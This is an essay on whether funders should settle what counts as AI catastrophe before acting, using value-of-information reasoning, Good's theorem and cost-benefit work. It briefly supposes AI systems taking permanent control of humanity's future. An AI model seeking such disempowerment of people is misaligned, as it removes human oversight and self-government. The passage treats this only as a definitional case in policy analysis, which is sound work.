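# When to settle what counts as AI catastrophe before acting

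## Rival definitions of catastrophe and how to value an answer

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence, or people's use of it, does civilisation-scale damage. Governments, researchers and philanthropic funders try to prevent one, but they disagree about what would count. Some mean human extinction. Others mean humanity surviving but permanently losing control of its future, a future far poorer than the one humanity might have had, enormous suffering, or the deaths and losses of people alive today.

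The disagreement matters because a measure that makes one of these outcomes less likely can make another more likely. People deciding how to use money, staff or political influence can first work out which outcomes they most need to avoid, by studying ethics, by debate or by asking those who stand to lose. Or they can act now on a working definition and correct it later. Whether inquiring first is worthwhile depends on how much they can learn, whether it would change what they do, and what they would lose by waiting.

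### What people mean by catastrophe

Even extinction, which seems the easiest candidate, is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two faults with defining catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. Second, she argues that the species does not matter as such. If humans evolved into something else, or were replaced by beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, an impartial observer need not see a disaster. She therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this definition, if sentient machines replaced humanity and lived well, no catastrophe of this kind need have occurred. Anyone who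 rejects that conclusion disagrees with Greaves about what is valuable, and rewording the definition will not resolve the disagreement.

Most writers on the subject use a broader idea, the loss of humanity's long-term potential. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk that something would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both parts, the premature extinction of intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves thinks this later wording is probably the most cited. An existential catastrophe is the event that such a risk threatens. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which Greaves also quotes,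 shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction because extinction also destroys that potential.

The broader definition includes disasters that people survive. Greaves gives the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, climate damage that greatly and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently. Bostrom calls such events "terminal". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls this usage idiosyncratic because the word ordinarily suggests that nobody is left.

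Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but irrecoverably lose control over their future, is a narrower worry that overlaps with the last of those examples. Control might pass to AI systems or to a handful of people who command them. Whether this destroys humanity's potential depends on how life goes afterwards and on what one values. People might live long and comfortable lives under machines they could never overrule. Someone who cares only about how well lives go could accept that world, but someone who values self-government for its own sake could not. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could, in principle, also count as an existential catastrophe.

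A concern with vast suffering adds outcomes to the list of catastrophes and also changes how they rank. Greaves points out that people who give reducing suffering strong priority over increasing happiness have less reason to think premature extinction is bad at all. For them, the worst AI future may be one in which a very large population lives in misery, and a measure that prevented human extinction but made such a future more likely could do harm overall. She also mentions writers who think an early end to humanity would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.

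The remaining definition counts large losses to people now alive. It fits "person-affecting" views in ethics, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Greaves notes that it is unclear what such views imply about extinction. Killing everyone alive would plainly be bad on these views. But if AI gave everyone now living a long and pleasant life and no one was born after them, humanity's potential would be gone, yet on the strictest version of this view nobody would have suffered a catastrophe. By contrast, a disaster that killed half the world and was followed by a complete recovery would be an immense loss to the living and perhaps only a small one to the long-term future.

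### Before or after, expected value or potential

Greaves's survey covers the further decisions needed to define catastrophe more broadly than extinction. She takes premature extinction as the benchmark and asks which other events are about as bad. This assumes that extinction is enormously bad, and she grants that people who reject that assumption would need another benchmark.

One decision is whether to judge an event by how things turn out or by how they look when it happens. Judged afterwards ("ex post"), an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, nobody living through an AI-assisted world dictatorship could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because it might still fall. Oddly,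 the definition would also count my helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if, through some untraceable chain of causes, it led to a permanent tyranny a century later.

Judged beforehand ("ex ante"), what counts is the loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. Greaves prefers this approach. Her test is roughly

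value expected before − value expected given the event > α × (value expected before − value expected given immediate extinction),

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

Greaves argues that defining catastrophe as a loss of "potential" is not a real alternative to defining it as a loss of expected value. If potential means the best future still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown does not reduce it, yet almost everyone would want to call that dictatorship a catastrophe. If potential means the value to be expected provided humanity acts as well as it can, the definition excludes the cases people worry about, since they fear a permanent tyranny because they do not expect humanity to act well under it. The remaining reading takes account of how likely the better and worse futures are, which makes it the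 same as expected value.

The expected-value approach has its own difficulty, which Greaves illustrates with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and AI makes its rule permanent, but only an inner circle knows this. Everyone else remains hopeful until the public finds out years later. If we update our probabilities on the news, expected value collapses on the day of the discovery, so the discovery seems to be the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this result by considering what the discovery would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. The discovery doesn't cause the lock-in, so the takeover still counts as the catastrophe, as intuition suggests.

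She also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this condition, the definition would include an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which everything returns to normal. In her final version, an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

### Words and values

Some of these decisions affect only how people talk. Greaves makes this point about her odd cases. Calling the helpful act at the roadside an existential catastrophe would not make it rational to spend a fortune preventing such acts, because no one could tell beforehand whether helping or not helping would lead to the tyranny. Calling the discovery in Secret lock-in a catastrophe would not misdirect resources either, since there is plausibly no way to make that discovery less likely without also making good news about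 the regime less likely. Two people could therefore disagree about both cases and still fund the same projects.

Stipulating what a word means teaches nothing about the world or about ethics. If a conference on AI risk votes to count permanent disempowerment as a "catastrophe", its members will know what the word means in one another's papers, but they will know no more than before about whether losing control would be as bad as extinction. Someone who could already rank every outcome AI might lead to, and judge how much better each was than the next, could choose what to do by weighting each outcome's value by its probability, and would not need a definition of catastrophe.

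Most people lack the moral information to do this. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines moral information as anything that ought to change a person's confidence in some fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience, an intuition or a moral fact. Learning that suffering outweighs happiness by more than one had thought would be moral information, and so would a good reason to believe that self-government has value apart from its effects on welfare. Such information can change which project deserves the money.

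Moral disagreement remains whether or not the definition of catastrophe includes a moral judgment. Two people who define catastrophe as extinction will agree about which events qualify but may dispute how bad those events are. If they define it as anything extremely bad, they agree that catastrophes are extremely bad but dispute which events qualify. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either definition for productive discussion.

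Definitions do affect choices when people use them in place of a full ranking of outcomes. Bostrom recommends a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. An organisation that follows the rule, or a funder who tells staff to work only on existential risks, will treat what falls inside the boundary very differently from what falls just outside it. The position of the boundary then matters a great deal, because someone built a value judgement into it. Greaves describes how people replace evaluative language with descriptive language that, given their own moral and factual beliefs, they think picks out the important cases. Someone with other beliefs may find that the description picks out the wrong cases. So a person who asks to "settle the definition first" may want to agree on vocabulary, which is useful and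 usually easy, or to learn which outcomes matter. The second is harder, and only it has a value that one can weigh against the effort it takes.

### What an answer is worth

Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected value of the best choice after learning it, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. MacAskill and his co-authors, who extend the method from factual to moral questions, illustrate it with an ice-cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. If the day is sunny, he will sell fifty cones at a profit of $1 each, and if it rains, he will sell none. If sun and rain are equally likely, he will make $15 on average after rent, so he should rent the stall. A perfect forecast would let him rent only on a sunny day, which raises his expected profit to $20, so the forecast is worth $5.

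The forecast is valuable only because it might stop him from renting the stall, so it would be worth nothing to him if he would rent whatever he heard. Its value is also separate from its price, since he may be able to look up the weather for free. The value grows in proportion to the stakes, so if every sum were ten times larger, the forecast would be worth $50.

The same method applies to someone who does not know what counts as an AI catastrophe. The following case and its numbers are invented. A funder can back one of two interventions. Intervention A would centralise advanced AI development in one international project. Intervention B would require AI developers to undergo audits and report incidents. She thinks A would do more to prevent extinction, because a single project has no rivals to race against. But A would also put the most powerful systems under one authority, making it more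 likely that humanity at large permanently loses control of its future. B would leave power spread out.

She is certain of these effects but unsure what counts as a catastrophe. She has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.7 that only extinction counts, and 0.3 that permanent disempowerment counts too. The table gives the value of each intervention on each view, with zero for doing nothing. It assumes that the two views' gains and losses can be compared on a common scale, which is disputed.

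| | Only extinction counts (credence 0.7) | Permanent disempowerment counts too (credence 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one international project | 100 | −50 | 55 |
| B: audits and incident reporting | 40 | 60 | 46 |

The last column averages each row, weighted by her credences, to give what MacAskill and his co-authors call an option's expected choiceworthiness. For A this is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, and for B it is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46. If she has to choose without further inquiry, she should choose A.

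Now suppose she could learn for certain which view is right. With probability 0.7 she would learn that only extinction counts, and she would choose A as before, worth 100. With probability 0.3 she would learn that disempowerment counts too, and she would switch to B, worth 60. Her expected value rises to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, so the answer is worth 88 − 55 = 33. All of that gain comes from the 0.3 chance that she switches and gets 60 instead of −50. The answer has to be moral information. If a committee merely told her that "catastrophe" officially includes disempowerment, her credences would stay at 0.7 and 0.3 and she would still choose A.

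### Answers that may be wrong

Nobody gets certain answers to moral questions. Let r be the reliability of an inquiry, the probability that it points to the correct view whichever view that is. It runs from one half, which is no better than tossing a coin, up to one. If the funder does whatever the inquiry recommends, she can expect

0.7 × [100r + 40(1 − r)] + 0.3 × [60r − 50(1 − r)] = 13 + 75r.

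Subtracting the 55 that she expects without any inquiry gives the value of the answer, 75r − 42, where r is its reliability. An answer that is 80% reliable is worth 18, just over half the 33 that a fully reliable answer is worth. At 60% the answer is worth 3, and at 56% it is worth nothing. Below 56% it is still worth nothing, because she would do better to ignore it.

The cut-off arises because she prefers B to A only when her credence that disempowerment counts as a catastrophe exceeds about 35%, and she starts at 30%. If an inquiry that is 80% reliable reports that disempowerment counts, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) raises her credence to about 63%, and she switches to B. The same report from an inquiry that is 60% reliable raises it to about 39%, so she still switches, though she then considers B only slightly better than A. At 55% reliability,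 the report raises her credence to about 34%, which doesn't change her choice.

An example from MacAskill and colleagues works the same way. The leader of a foundation must give $10 million either to a charity that prevents malaria or to a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral weight, and she sees a 1% chance that they matter enough to make the campaign 38 times as good as the malaria grant. Certainty about the hens would be worth $3.7 million to her. If she thinks the balance of philosophical argument favours the right view 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million, and at 75% about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention even if the argument favoured the hens. Her cut-off is higher than that of the funder in the AI example because she starts out much surer of one view. In both cases,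 the inquiry loses all its value while it is still right more often than a coin toss, so moral reflection may not be worth paying for even if it teaches a person something.

### Good's theorem

One can ignore a poor answer without loss, which suggests that a rational person can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem behind the proof to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. One can work out a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact together with everything else known about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should use the second figure rather than the first when betting.

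Good's answer was that, so long as looking costs nothing, the expected utility of looking and then choosing is at least as great as that of choosing straight away. It is strictly greater unless some one option would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. His proof depends on a small piece of mathematics:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

Here j is an option, k is a possible finding, and g(k, j) is the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected value of option j given that finding. The chooser picks the best option for each finding on the left-hand side, and a single option for all findings on the right-hand side. Picking separately cannot do worse, because she can always pick the same option every time.

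The invented example shows this with an answer that is certain to be correct. Weighted by the funder's credences, A contributes 70 on the first view and −15 on the second, while B contributes 28 and 18. If she must choose the same option under both views, she gets 55 from A or 46 from B. If she can choose the better option under each view, she gets 70 + 18 = 88. The theorem also explains why the value of a weak answer stops at zero even though the formula 75r − 42 keeps falling. Obeying a coin toss would leave her 4.5 worse off, so a rational chooser would ignore it.

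Others had reached the result before Good. Torsell lists Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a two-page note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished when he died in 1930.

For moral questions, the most useful extension is in *The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Good's proof concerns experiments with definite results, and a month spent thinking about ethics is not an experiment. Paul Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had already shown that the theorem holds for evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain. Skyrms drops nearly every assumption about where a change of belief comes from, so it may come from thought alone. He keeps the condition that you trust the process to be one of learning. This means that if you suppose you will end up with a particular probability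 for some claim, you should, on that supposition, give the claim that probability now.

People do not always meet this condition. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should not want the experiment. More realistically, a funder might expect that a year among persuasive colleagues would change her values through social pressure instead of good reasons. The theorem then gives her no reason to spend the year with them. The theorem also requires that she expect to act on what she learns. Skyrms's example of someone who fails this requirement is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option.

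Good's theorem also depends on the choice of decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box, which visibly contains $1,000. Before you choose, she offers you a free look inside the closed box. If you followed evidential decision theory, you would refuse, because after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and that is evidence that the closed box is empty. Wolfgang Schwarz says in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false when stated without its presuppositions.

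The presupposition that matters most for AI policy is that seeking an answer changes nothing else. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and Abbott keeps asking whether it is still dry. When the moment comes, Costello says he is sure it is, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test gave him a reliable answer but used up the match. Similarly, a long moral inquiry can end too late for anyone to act on its answer.

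## The case for settling the definition first

Few people who want to prevent a catastrophe are likely to spend too long on ethics. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that probably less than 0.05% of the world's annual output goes towards asking directly what we ought to do. World output was about $127 trillion when they wrote, so that is less than about $60 billion a year. They admit that the amount is very hard to measure, and they base their estimate on British government spending. In 2016 the government spent £772 billion, of which its research councils gave £300 million, or 0.04%, to the humanities and the economic and social sciences. Most of that money paid for factual research, and they would be surprised if the world as a whole put a larger share into moral questions than a rich government does.

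According to the book, charitable foundations rarely pay for moral research either. A foundation typically picks a cause, such as education or climate change, and then tries to spend its money well within that cause. Choosing between causes requires ethical judgements, but foundations spend very little on choosing well. The book names one notable exception, the funder Good Ventures and its adviser, the Open Philanthropy Project. An AI safety funder who takes "existential risk" as her field and compares projects only within it repeats this pattern, because someone else has already decided which outcomes belong in the field.

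The history of moral error makes this neglect look dangerous. Common opinions about who deserved moral concern, as well as self-interest, helped to drive slavery, the subjection of women, the persecution of gay people and the Holocaust. MacAskill and his co-authors think it would be extremely surprising if the present generation were the first to get morality even broadly right, and they conclude that moral research is among the most important priorities of our time. If they are right, today's favoured definitions of AI catastrophe may contain a serious mistake, perhaps by ignoring beings whose suffering matters. A funder who relied on one could spend decades preventing the wrong outcome. Others conclude from the same history that humanity should reach safety first and do its moral thinking afterwards.

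The book also answers the worry that philosophy changes nothing. The typical moral philosopher may have almost no influence, but average influence is high because a few have had a great deal. Its examples are John Locke's influence on the American Revolution, John Stuart Mill's on votes for women, Karl Marx's on socialism and communism, and Peter Singer's on the animal rights movement. These cases are good evidence that moral ideas can spread, but weaker evidence that funding more of them improves the world. Anyone who thinks one of these four did great harm has reason to fear bad moral research as well as to want good research.

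### What a 1% doubt is worth

The foundation leader with $10 million to give shows how a small doubt can justify spending a large sum. She believes that every $100 for malaria nets buys one extra year of healthy life, or quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The same $100 given to the campaign against cages would give 3,800 hens a year outside a cage. She has 1% credence that each hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a QALY.

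Her $10 million would therefore buy 100,000 QALYs through malaria nets. Given to the campaign, it would do as much good as 3.8 million QALYs if hens matter and none if they do not, an average of 38,000, so she should buy the nets. If she could first find out for certain whether hens matter, there is a 99% chance she would still buy the nets and a 1% chance she would switch to the campaign and do 3.7 million QALYs' worth of extra good. Finding out would therefore add an average of 37,000 QALYs, which would cost $3.7 million to buy with nets.

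That sum comes on top of the $10 million. If her budget is fixed, the money for the inquiry has to come out of the grant. If the inquiry gave a certain answer, she would expect the full $10 million to produce 137,000 QALYs instead of 100,000, so she breaks even when she keeps 100/137 of her budget for the grant and spends the other 27%, or $2.7 million, on the answer. The percentage would be the same for a budget of any size.

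The share falls quickly as the answer becomes less reliable.

| Reliability of the answer | Largest share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2.9% |
| 70% | nothing |

The 18.5% is the book's figure, though calculating it from the book's own numbers gives about 19%. The answer is worth $13.6 million × r − $9.9 million, where r is its reliability, so it is worth nothing if r is about 73% or lower.

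The steep fall comes from false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 leaders like her consulted a literature that is right 90% of the time, and that hens mattered in ten of their cases, as her 1% credence implies. The literature would indicate that hens matter in 108 cases and be wrong in 99 of them, so a favourable report raises her credence only to 8.3%. She should still switch, because the campaign is so much better if hens matter that a credence of 2.6% is enough. At 75% reliability, a favourable report raises her credence to 2.9%, barely above that threshold. At 70%, it raises her credence only to 2.3%, which is too low to justify switching.

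Resolving a 1% doubt is worth so much in this example for two reasons. First, the campaign would do far more good than the nets if the unlikely view is right. If it were only twice as good on that view, a certain answer would be worth $100,000, or about 1% of her budget. Second, she is already close to switching. A leader whose credence was 2.6% would find the two grants equally attractive, and a certain answer would be worth about $9.7 million to her, nearly as much as the grant itself. So the case for inquiry is strongest for people who can hardly decide between their options. The invented AI funder is one of them, since she starts only about five percentage points short of switching to audits. If the good she does grows in proportion to her spending, she could give up three-eighths of her budget for a certain answer, and about a quarter for one that is 80% reliable.

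The high stakes of AI do not by themselves make almost any amount of moral inquiry worthwhile. Higher stakes make the answer more valuable, but they also make every dollar spent on direct action more valuable, so the share that inquiry deserves stays at 27%. Higher stakes favour inquiry only because its cost does not rise with them. Reading the literature on animal ethics costs a foundation with $10 billion no more than it costs one with $10 million, but the answer is worth a thousand times as much to the larger foundation. Other people can also use an answer once someone finds it. MacAskill and his co-authors say that moral information that changes a society's views multiplies the value of whatever that society does afterwards.

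### Worth and price

The same chapter applies the method to a career choice. Sophie, a bright student from a poor British family, could work for a charity and save a hundred lives in developing countries. Or she could become a lawyer and pay for better housing and health insurance for 22 relatives, improving each of their lives by 30%. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and has a 5% credence that they matter equally. If a 30% improvement counts as 0.3 of a life saved, law is worth 660 units of value, compared with an expected 595 for the charity.

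Certainty about the moral question would be worth 467 units to her, most of what she expects from a career in law. With only forty working years, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of them studying ethics if that would settle the question.

The book does not advise Sophie to study for sixteen years, because she may find the answer in far less time than it would be worth spending. She may learn most of what she needs in the first few years, and another decade might add too little to justify the time. People also tend to do more good late in their careers, so losing years from the end means losing more good, and some careers are closed to people who start late. Even so, according to the book, a better moral view could make someone's remaining work ten times as valuable. Sophie could then justify studying for half her working life even if 80% of her good would normally come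 in the second half, because ten times the remaining 20% is still twice what she would have done without studying.

Even a large estimate of what an answer is worth is therefore only an upper limit on what to spend looking for it. If settling the definition of AI catastrophe were worth a quarter of a funder's budget, she might get most of that benefit from six months studying the best arguments on each side. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest that she estimate the value of further inquiry by asking how likely she is to change her mind for good reasons within a given period, and how much better her new choice would be. She can base these estimates on how many months she has already spent on the question, how often her view changed and how much each change mattered. If she has no such record, she can use other people's.

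Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who commented on the book, objected that frequent changes of mind may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. The authors accept that people often overreact to new moral arguments, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also keep people from changing their minds when they should. That reply does not show how large the benefit is, and philosophers disagree about how reliable moral inquiry is.

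### Putting both views on one scale

The $3.7 million also depends on the stipulation that the foundation leader believes a year of healthy human life is worth the same whether or not hens matter. An earlier chapter of the same book explains why this is a substantial assumption. Suppose someone thinks human welfare counts for 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but wonders whether the two might count equally. She could be wondering whether animals matter far more than she thought, or whether humans matter far less. MacAskill and his co-authors think a person can legitimately give some credence to each view. In their example, eating chicken risks a grave wrong only for someone who takes the first view seriously.

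The second kind of comparison would make the foundation leader's inquiry less valuable. Suppose that, on the view where hens matter, a QALY is worth only a hundredth of what it is worth on the other view, and a hen's year is worth a hundredth of that. The campaign would still be 38 times as good as the nets if hens mattered, but choosing wrongly would lose much less value. Learning the answer for certain would then be worth about $37,000, even though neither the facts about hens nor her credences had changed.

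Anyone who wonders whether permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction faces a similar choice. They may suspect that disempowerment is much worse than they had thought, or that extinction is less bad. An inquiry looks far more valuable under the first suspicion, so they need to work out which one they have before deciding how much time and money to spend on it.

In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) studies what information is worth but sets aside information about values, partly because its worth may not be well defined. He argues that people can compare value across moral theories only sometimes. Where two moral views share no common scale, no calculation can show whether an answer deserves a quarter of a budget or a fraction of 1%. Harris does not oppose more research, and he finds it shocking how little work exists on whether society gets good value from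 paying people to study decision-making.

### Finding better versions of an option

People can gain from reflecting on what they want without ever learning which moral view is correct. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for this kind of reflection. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After more thought or discussion, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. There are several ways to divide the orange, and one of them gives each person the part they want.

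The proof treats this discovery as splitting a coarse option into finer ones. Suppose that a person's best option is A, and that a closer look would divide A into two more specific acts, worth u₁ and u₂. If she chose A without specifying which, she would end up doing the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. She does not yet know these numbers, but she has beliefs about what they might turn out to be. A condition called the refinement reflection principle links those beliefs to her present judgement:

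value of A now = expected value of [q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].

In other words, she does not expect a closer look to make A seem better or worse on average. If she did, she should already have changed her valuation of A. Her valuation can still be wrong, as long as she does not expect it to be wrong in a particular direction.

A second condition is that she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above the average whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. Looking first lets her choose the better act instead of accepting the average, so she expects to do strictly better by looking, provided that looking is free. Unlike the free evidence in Good's theorem, refinement has a positive expected value even if she would never have left A for a rival, because she can still pick the better version of A.

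The invented AI funder could use this result. She values Intervention A, the single international project, at 55. Suppose she discovers that the project could either be run by a single government or be shared among many governments, any of which could halt the work. If nobody specifies the form, she thinks each is equally likely. Both forms are worth 100 if only extinction counts. If permanent disempowerment counts too, the first is worth −100 and the second is worth 0. Her credences in the two definitions are still 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, so the first form has an expected value of 40 and the second of 70. The average is 55, as the reflection principle requires. She gains 15 by backing shared control instead of leaving the form unspecified.

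She has found a design that does less harm if disempowerment is a catastrophe, without learning whether it is one. The discovery also lowers the value of a certain answer to the moral question from 33 to 18. With that answer she could expect 88, because she would choose the shared project if only extinction counts and audits otherwise, but she can already expect 70 without it. If she found a form of the project that was worth 100 if only extinction counts and more than 60 otherwise, it would beat the audits on both views, and the answer would be worth nothing to her.

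London and Mohseni prove a similar result for dilemmas in which two values, such as honesty and compassion, favour different acts. Splitting one of the acts into more specific versions may reveal one that is best by both standards. There is some chance of this unless the person is already certain that no such version exists, but the proof does not show that the chance is large. London and Mohseni say this refinement "bypasses rather than resolves" uncertainty about how to weigh the values. The result is a reason to think about the design of options before committing to one. But someone who wants to act on a provisional definition of catastrophe could accept the theorem and look for better options while acting.

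The result also assumes that the person can choose between the finer acts. Suppose a funder could pay for a campaign in favour of an international project but had no say over who would run it. She would gain little from telling the project's two forms apart. She might learn that the project was more or less dangerous than she had assumed, but she couldn't choose the safer form.

Refinement may be most useful between people who disagree. London and Mohseni examine a standard model of bargaining in which two parties divide something valuable. If the parties might value its parts differently, splitting it into those parts raises what both expect to receive. The expected gain is largest when their priorities are opposed, as with the seeds and the rind. Suppose that one group of AI funders mainly fears extinction and another mainly fears the loss of human control. They might agree on a project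 with the strict technical safeguards the first group wants and the shared government the second wants, without agreeing on what a catastrophe is. The model assumes that both sides have the same beliefs about what refinement may reveal and know that they do. London and Mohseni acknowledge that the gains may shrink without this common knowledge.

Refining takes time, so London and Mohseni also work out when to stop. They assume that every refinement costs the same and that each is expected to yield less than the one before, until the yield shrinks to nothing. The best policy is then to continue while the next refinement is expected to yield at least what it costs. If the funder expected gains of 15, 6 and 2 from three successive refinements, and each cost 4, she would make the first two and stop, leaving her 13 better off. If each cost more than 15, she should act at once. London and Mohseni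 sum up their view of rational choice as "refine, then maximize", but by their own rule a person should sometimes skip the first step. The rule also takes the cost as known and constant. Someone who expects the cost of delay to rise each month has a reason to stop earlier. London and Mohseni leave the case of uncertain costs to later work.

### Research against direct action

Moral inquiry competes for money with both factual research and direct action. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, asks how much to spend on studying global catastrophic risks (GCRs), the risks of events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilisation, and how much on reducing them. The usual method would require a dollar value for preventing such a catastrophe. Barrett reports that published values run from $10 billion to infinity, depending partly on the definition of global catastrophe. Lowering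 the probability of a catastrophe by one in a thousand would therefore justify spending up to $10 million at the lowest value and any sum at the highest.

So wide a range seems to support those who want to settle the definition first. Barrett finds a way around it. He compares measures by how far they lower the annual probability of a global catastrophe for each dollar spent. If every catastrophe counts as equally bad, its badness affects all the measures alike and drops out of the comparison. A funder should then be willing to pay for research until the best measure after research, with the research bill added to its cost, buys no more safety per dollar than the best measure without research. In words, his formula is

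value of research = expected value of [cost before × (reduction after ÷ reduction before) − cost after].

"Before" refers to the measure she would choose without the research, and "after" to the one she would choose with it. Each reduction is a fall in the annual probability of catastrophe. Suppose her best measure without the research costs $10 billion, and the research would lead her to another at the same price that lowers the probability 1.5 times as much. She could then pay up to $5 billion for the research.

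Barrett illustrates the method with a deliberately simple model of two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over thirty years. Storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion, but it would help people survive a nuclear war as well as an impact. Tracking lowers the risk about twenty times as much per dollar as storing food if the model leaves out nuclear war, but storing food does about two and a half times as well as tracking if the model includes it. The ranking reverses because nuclear war is much more likely than an impact. Barrett takes 1 in 10,000 as the most likely annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war, while the visible asteroids that astronomers have not yet found pose an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million.

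Perfect factual information is worth $400 million if the model leaves out nuclear war and $2 billion if it includes it. These figures need some caution because Barrett's formula can give a positive value to research that would not change which measure is best, while the usual definition would value that research at zero. The difference matters most for the $400 million figure, since without nuclear war the model already gives a 99.9% probability that asteroid tracking is the better buy.

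Whether to include nuclear war is a question about which hazards to study, not a moral dispute about what makes an outcome terrible. The example still supports the view that the boundary of "catastrophe" needs attention early, because moving it changed both the best measure and the estimated value of further research. A funder who had not decided whether permanent disempowerment counted would have the same difficulty judging how much to spend on forecasting it.

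Barrett's method cannot settle that question for an AI funder, because it treats all catastrophes as equally bad, and people who argue about extinction, disempowerment and mass suffering disagree about how bad each one is. He recognises that people set the threshold for a global catastrophe in different places and that this can affect decisions. He advises varying the threshold, seeing whether the recommended measure changes, and preferring measures that do well across the range. The funder could make the same check with definitions of catastrophe before paying for any moral research. If she would choose the same project under every definition she takes seriously, she could fund it straight away. If her choice depended on the definition, she would know which disagreement to study first.

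## The case for acting now on a provisional definition

People who want to act now on AI risk believe that many decisions would be the same under every serious definition of catastrophe, so settling on one first would not improve them. For example, an AI disaster that killed most people on Earth would be terrible on almost any moral view, so a government can fund measures against it without deciding whether the loss of future generations would make it even worse. Supporters of acting now also doubt that waiting would bring agreement, since moral disputes rarely end. They think a rough definition is enough to start with because they can revise it as they learn.

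Public opinion gives some support to the claim that moral disputes about catastrophe may take a long time to settle. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that almost wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But the survey could also encourage those who want to settle the question first, because a little reflection changed many people's answers.

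### What the interests of living people justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe even if future generations do not matter. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with basing government policy on that argument. Many people reject its premise, and anyone who accepts it should be willing to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate.

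They use a standard cost-benefit analysis instead, the kind American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years from AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%). They put the combined risk at 17% or more, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, such an event would kill at least five in nine people. An average American would therefore have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

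The measures they recommend include prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit as follows:

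- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
- The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving one life is $7 million, so those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

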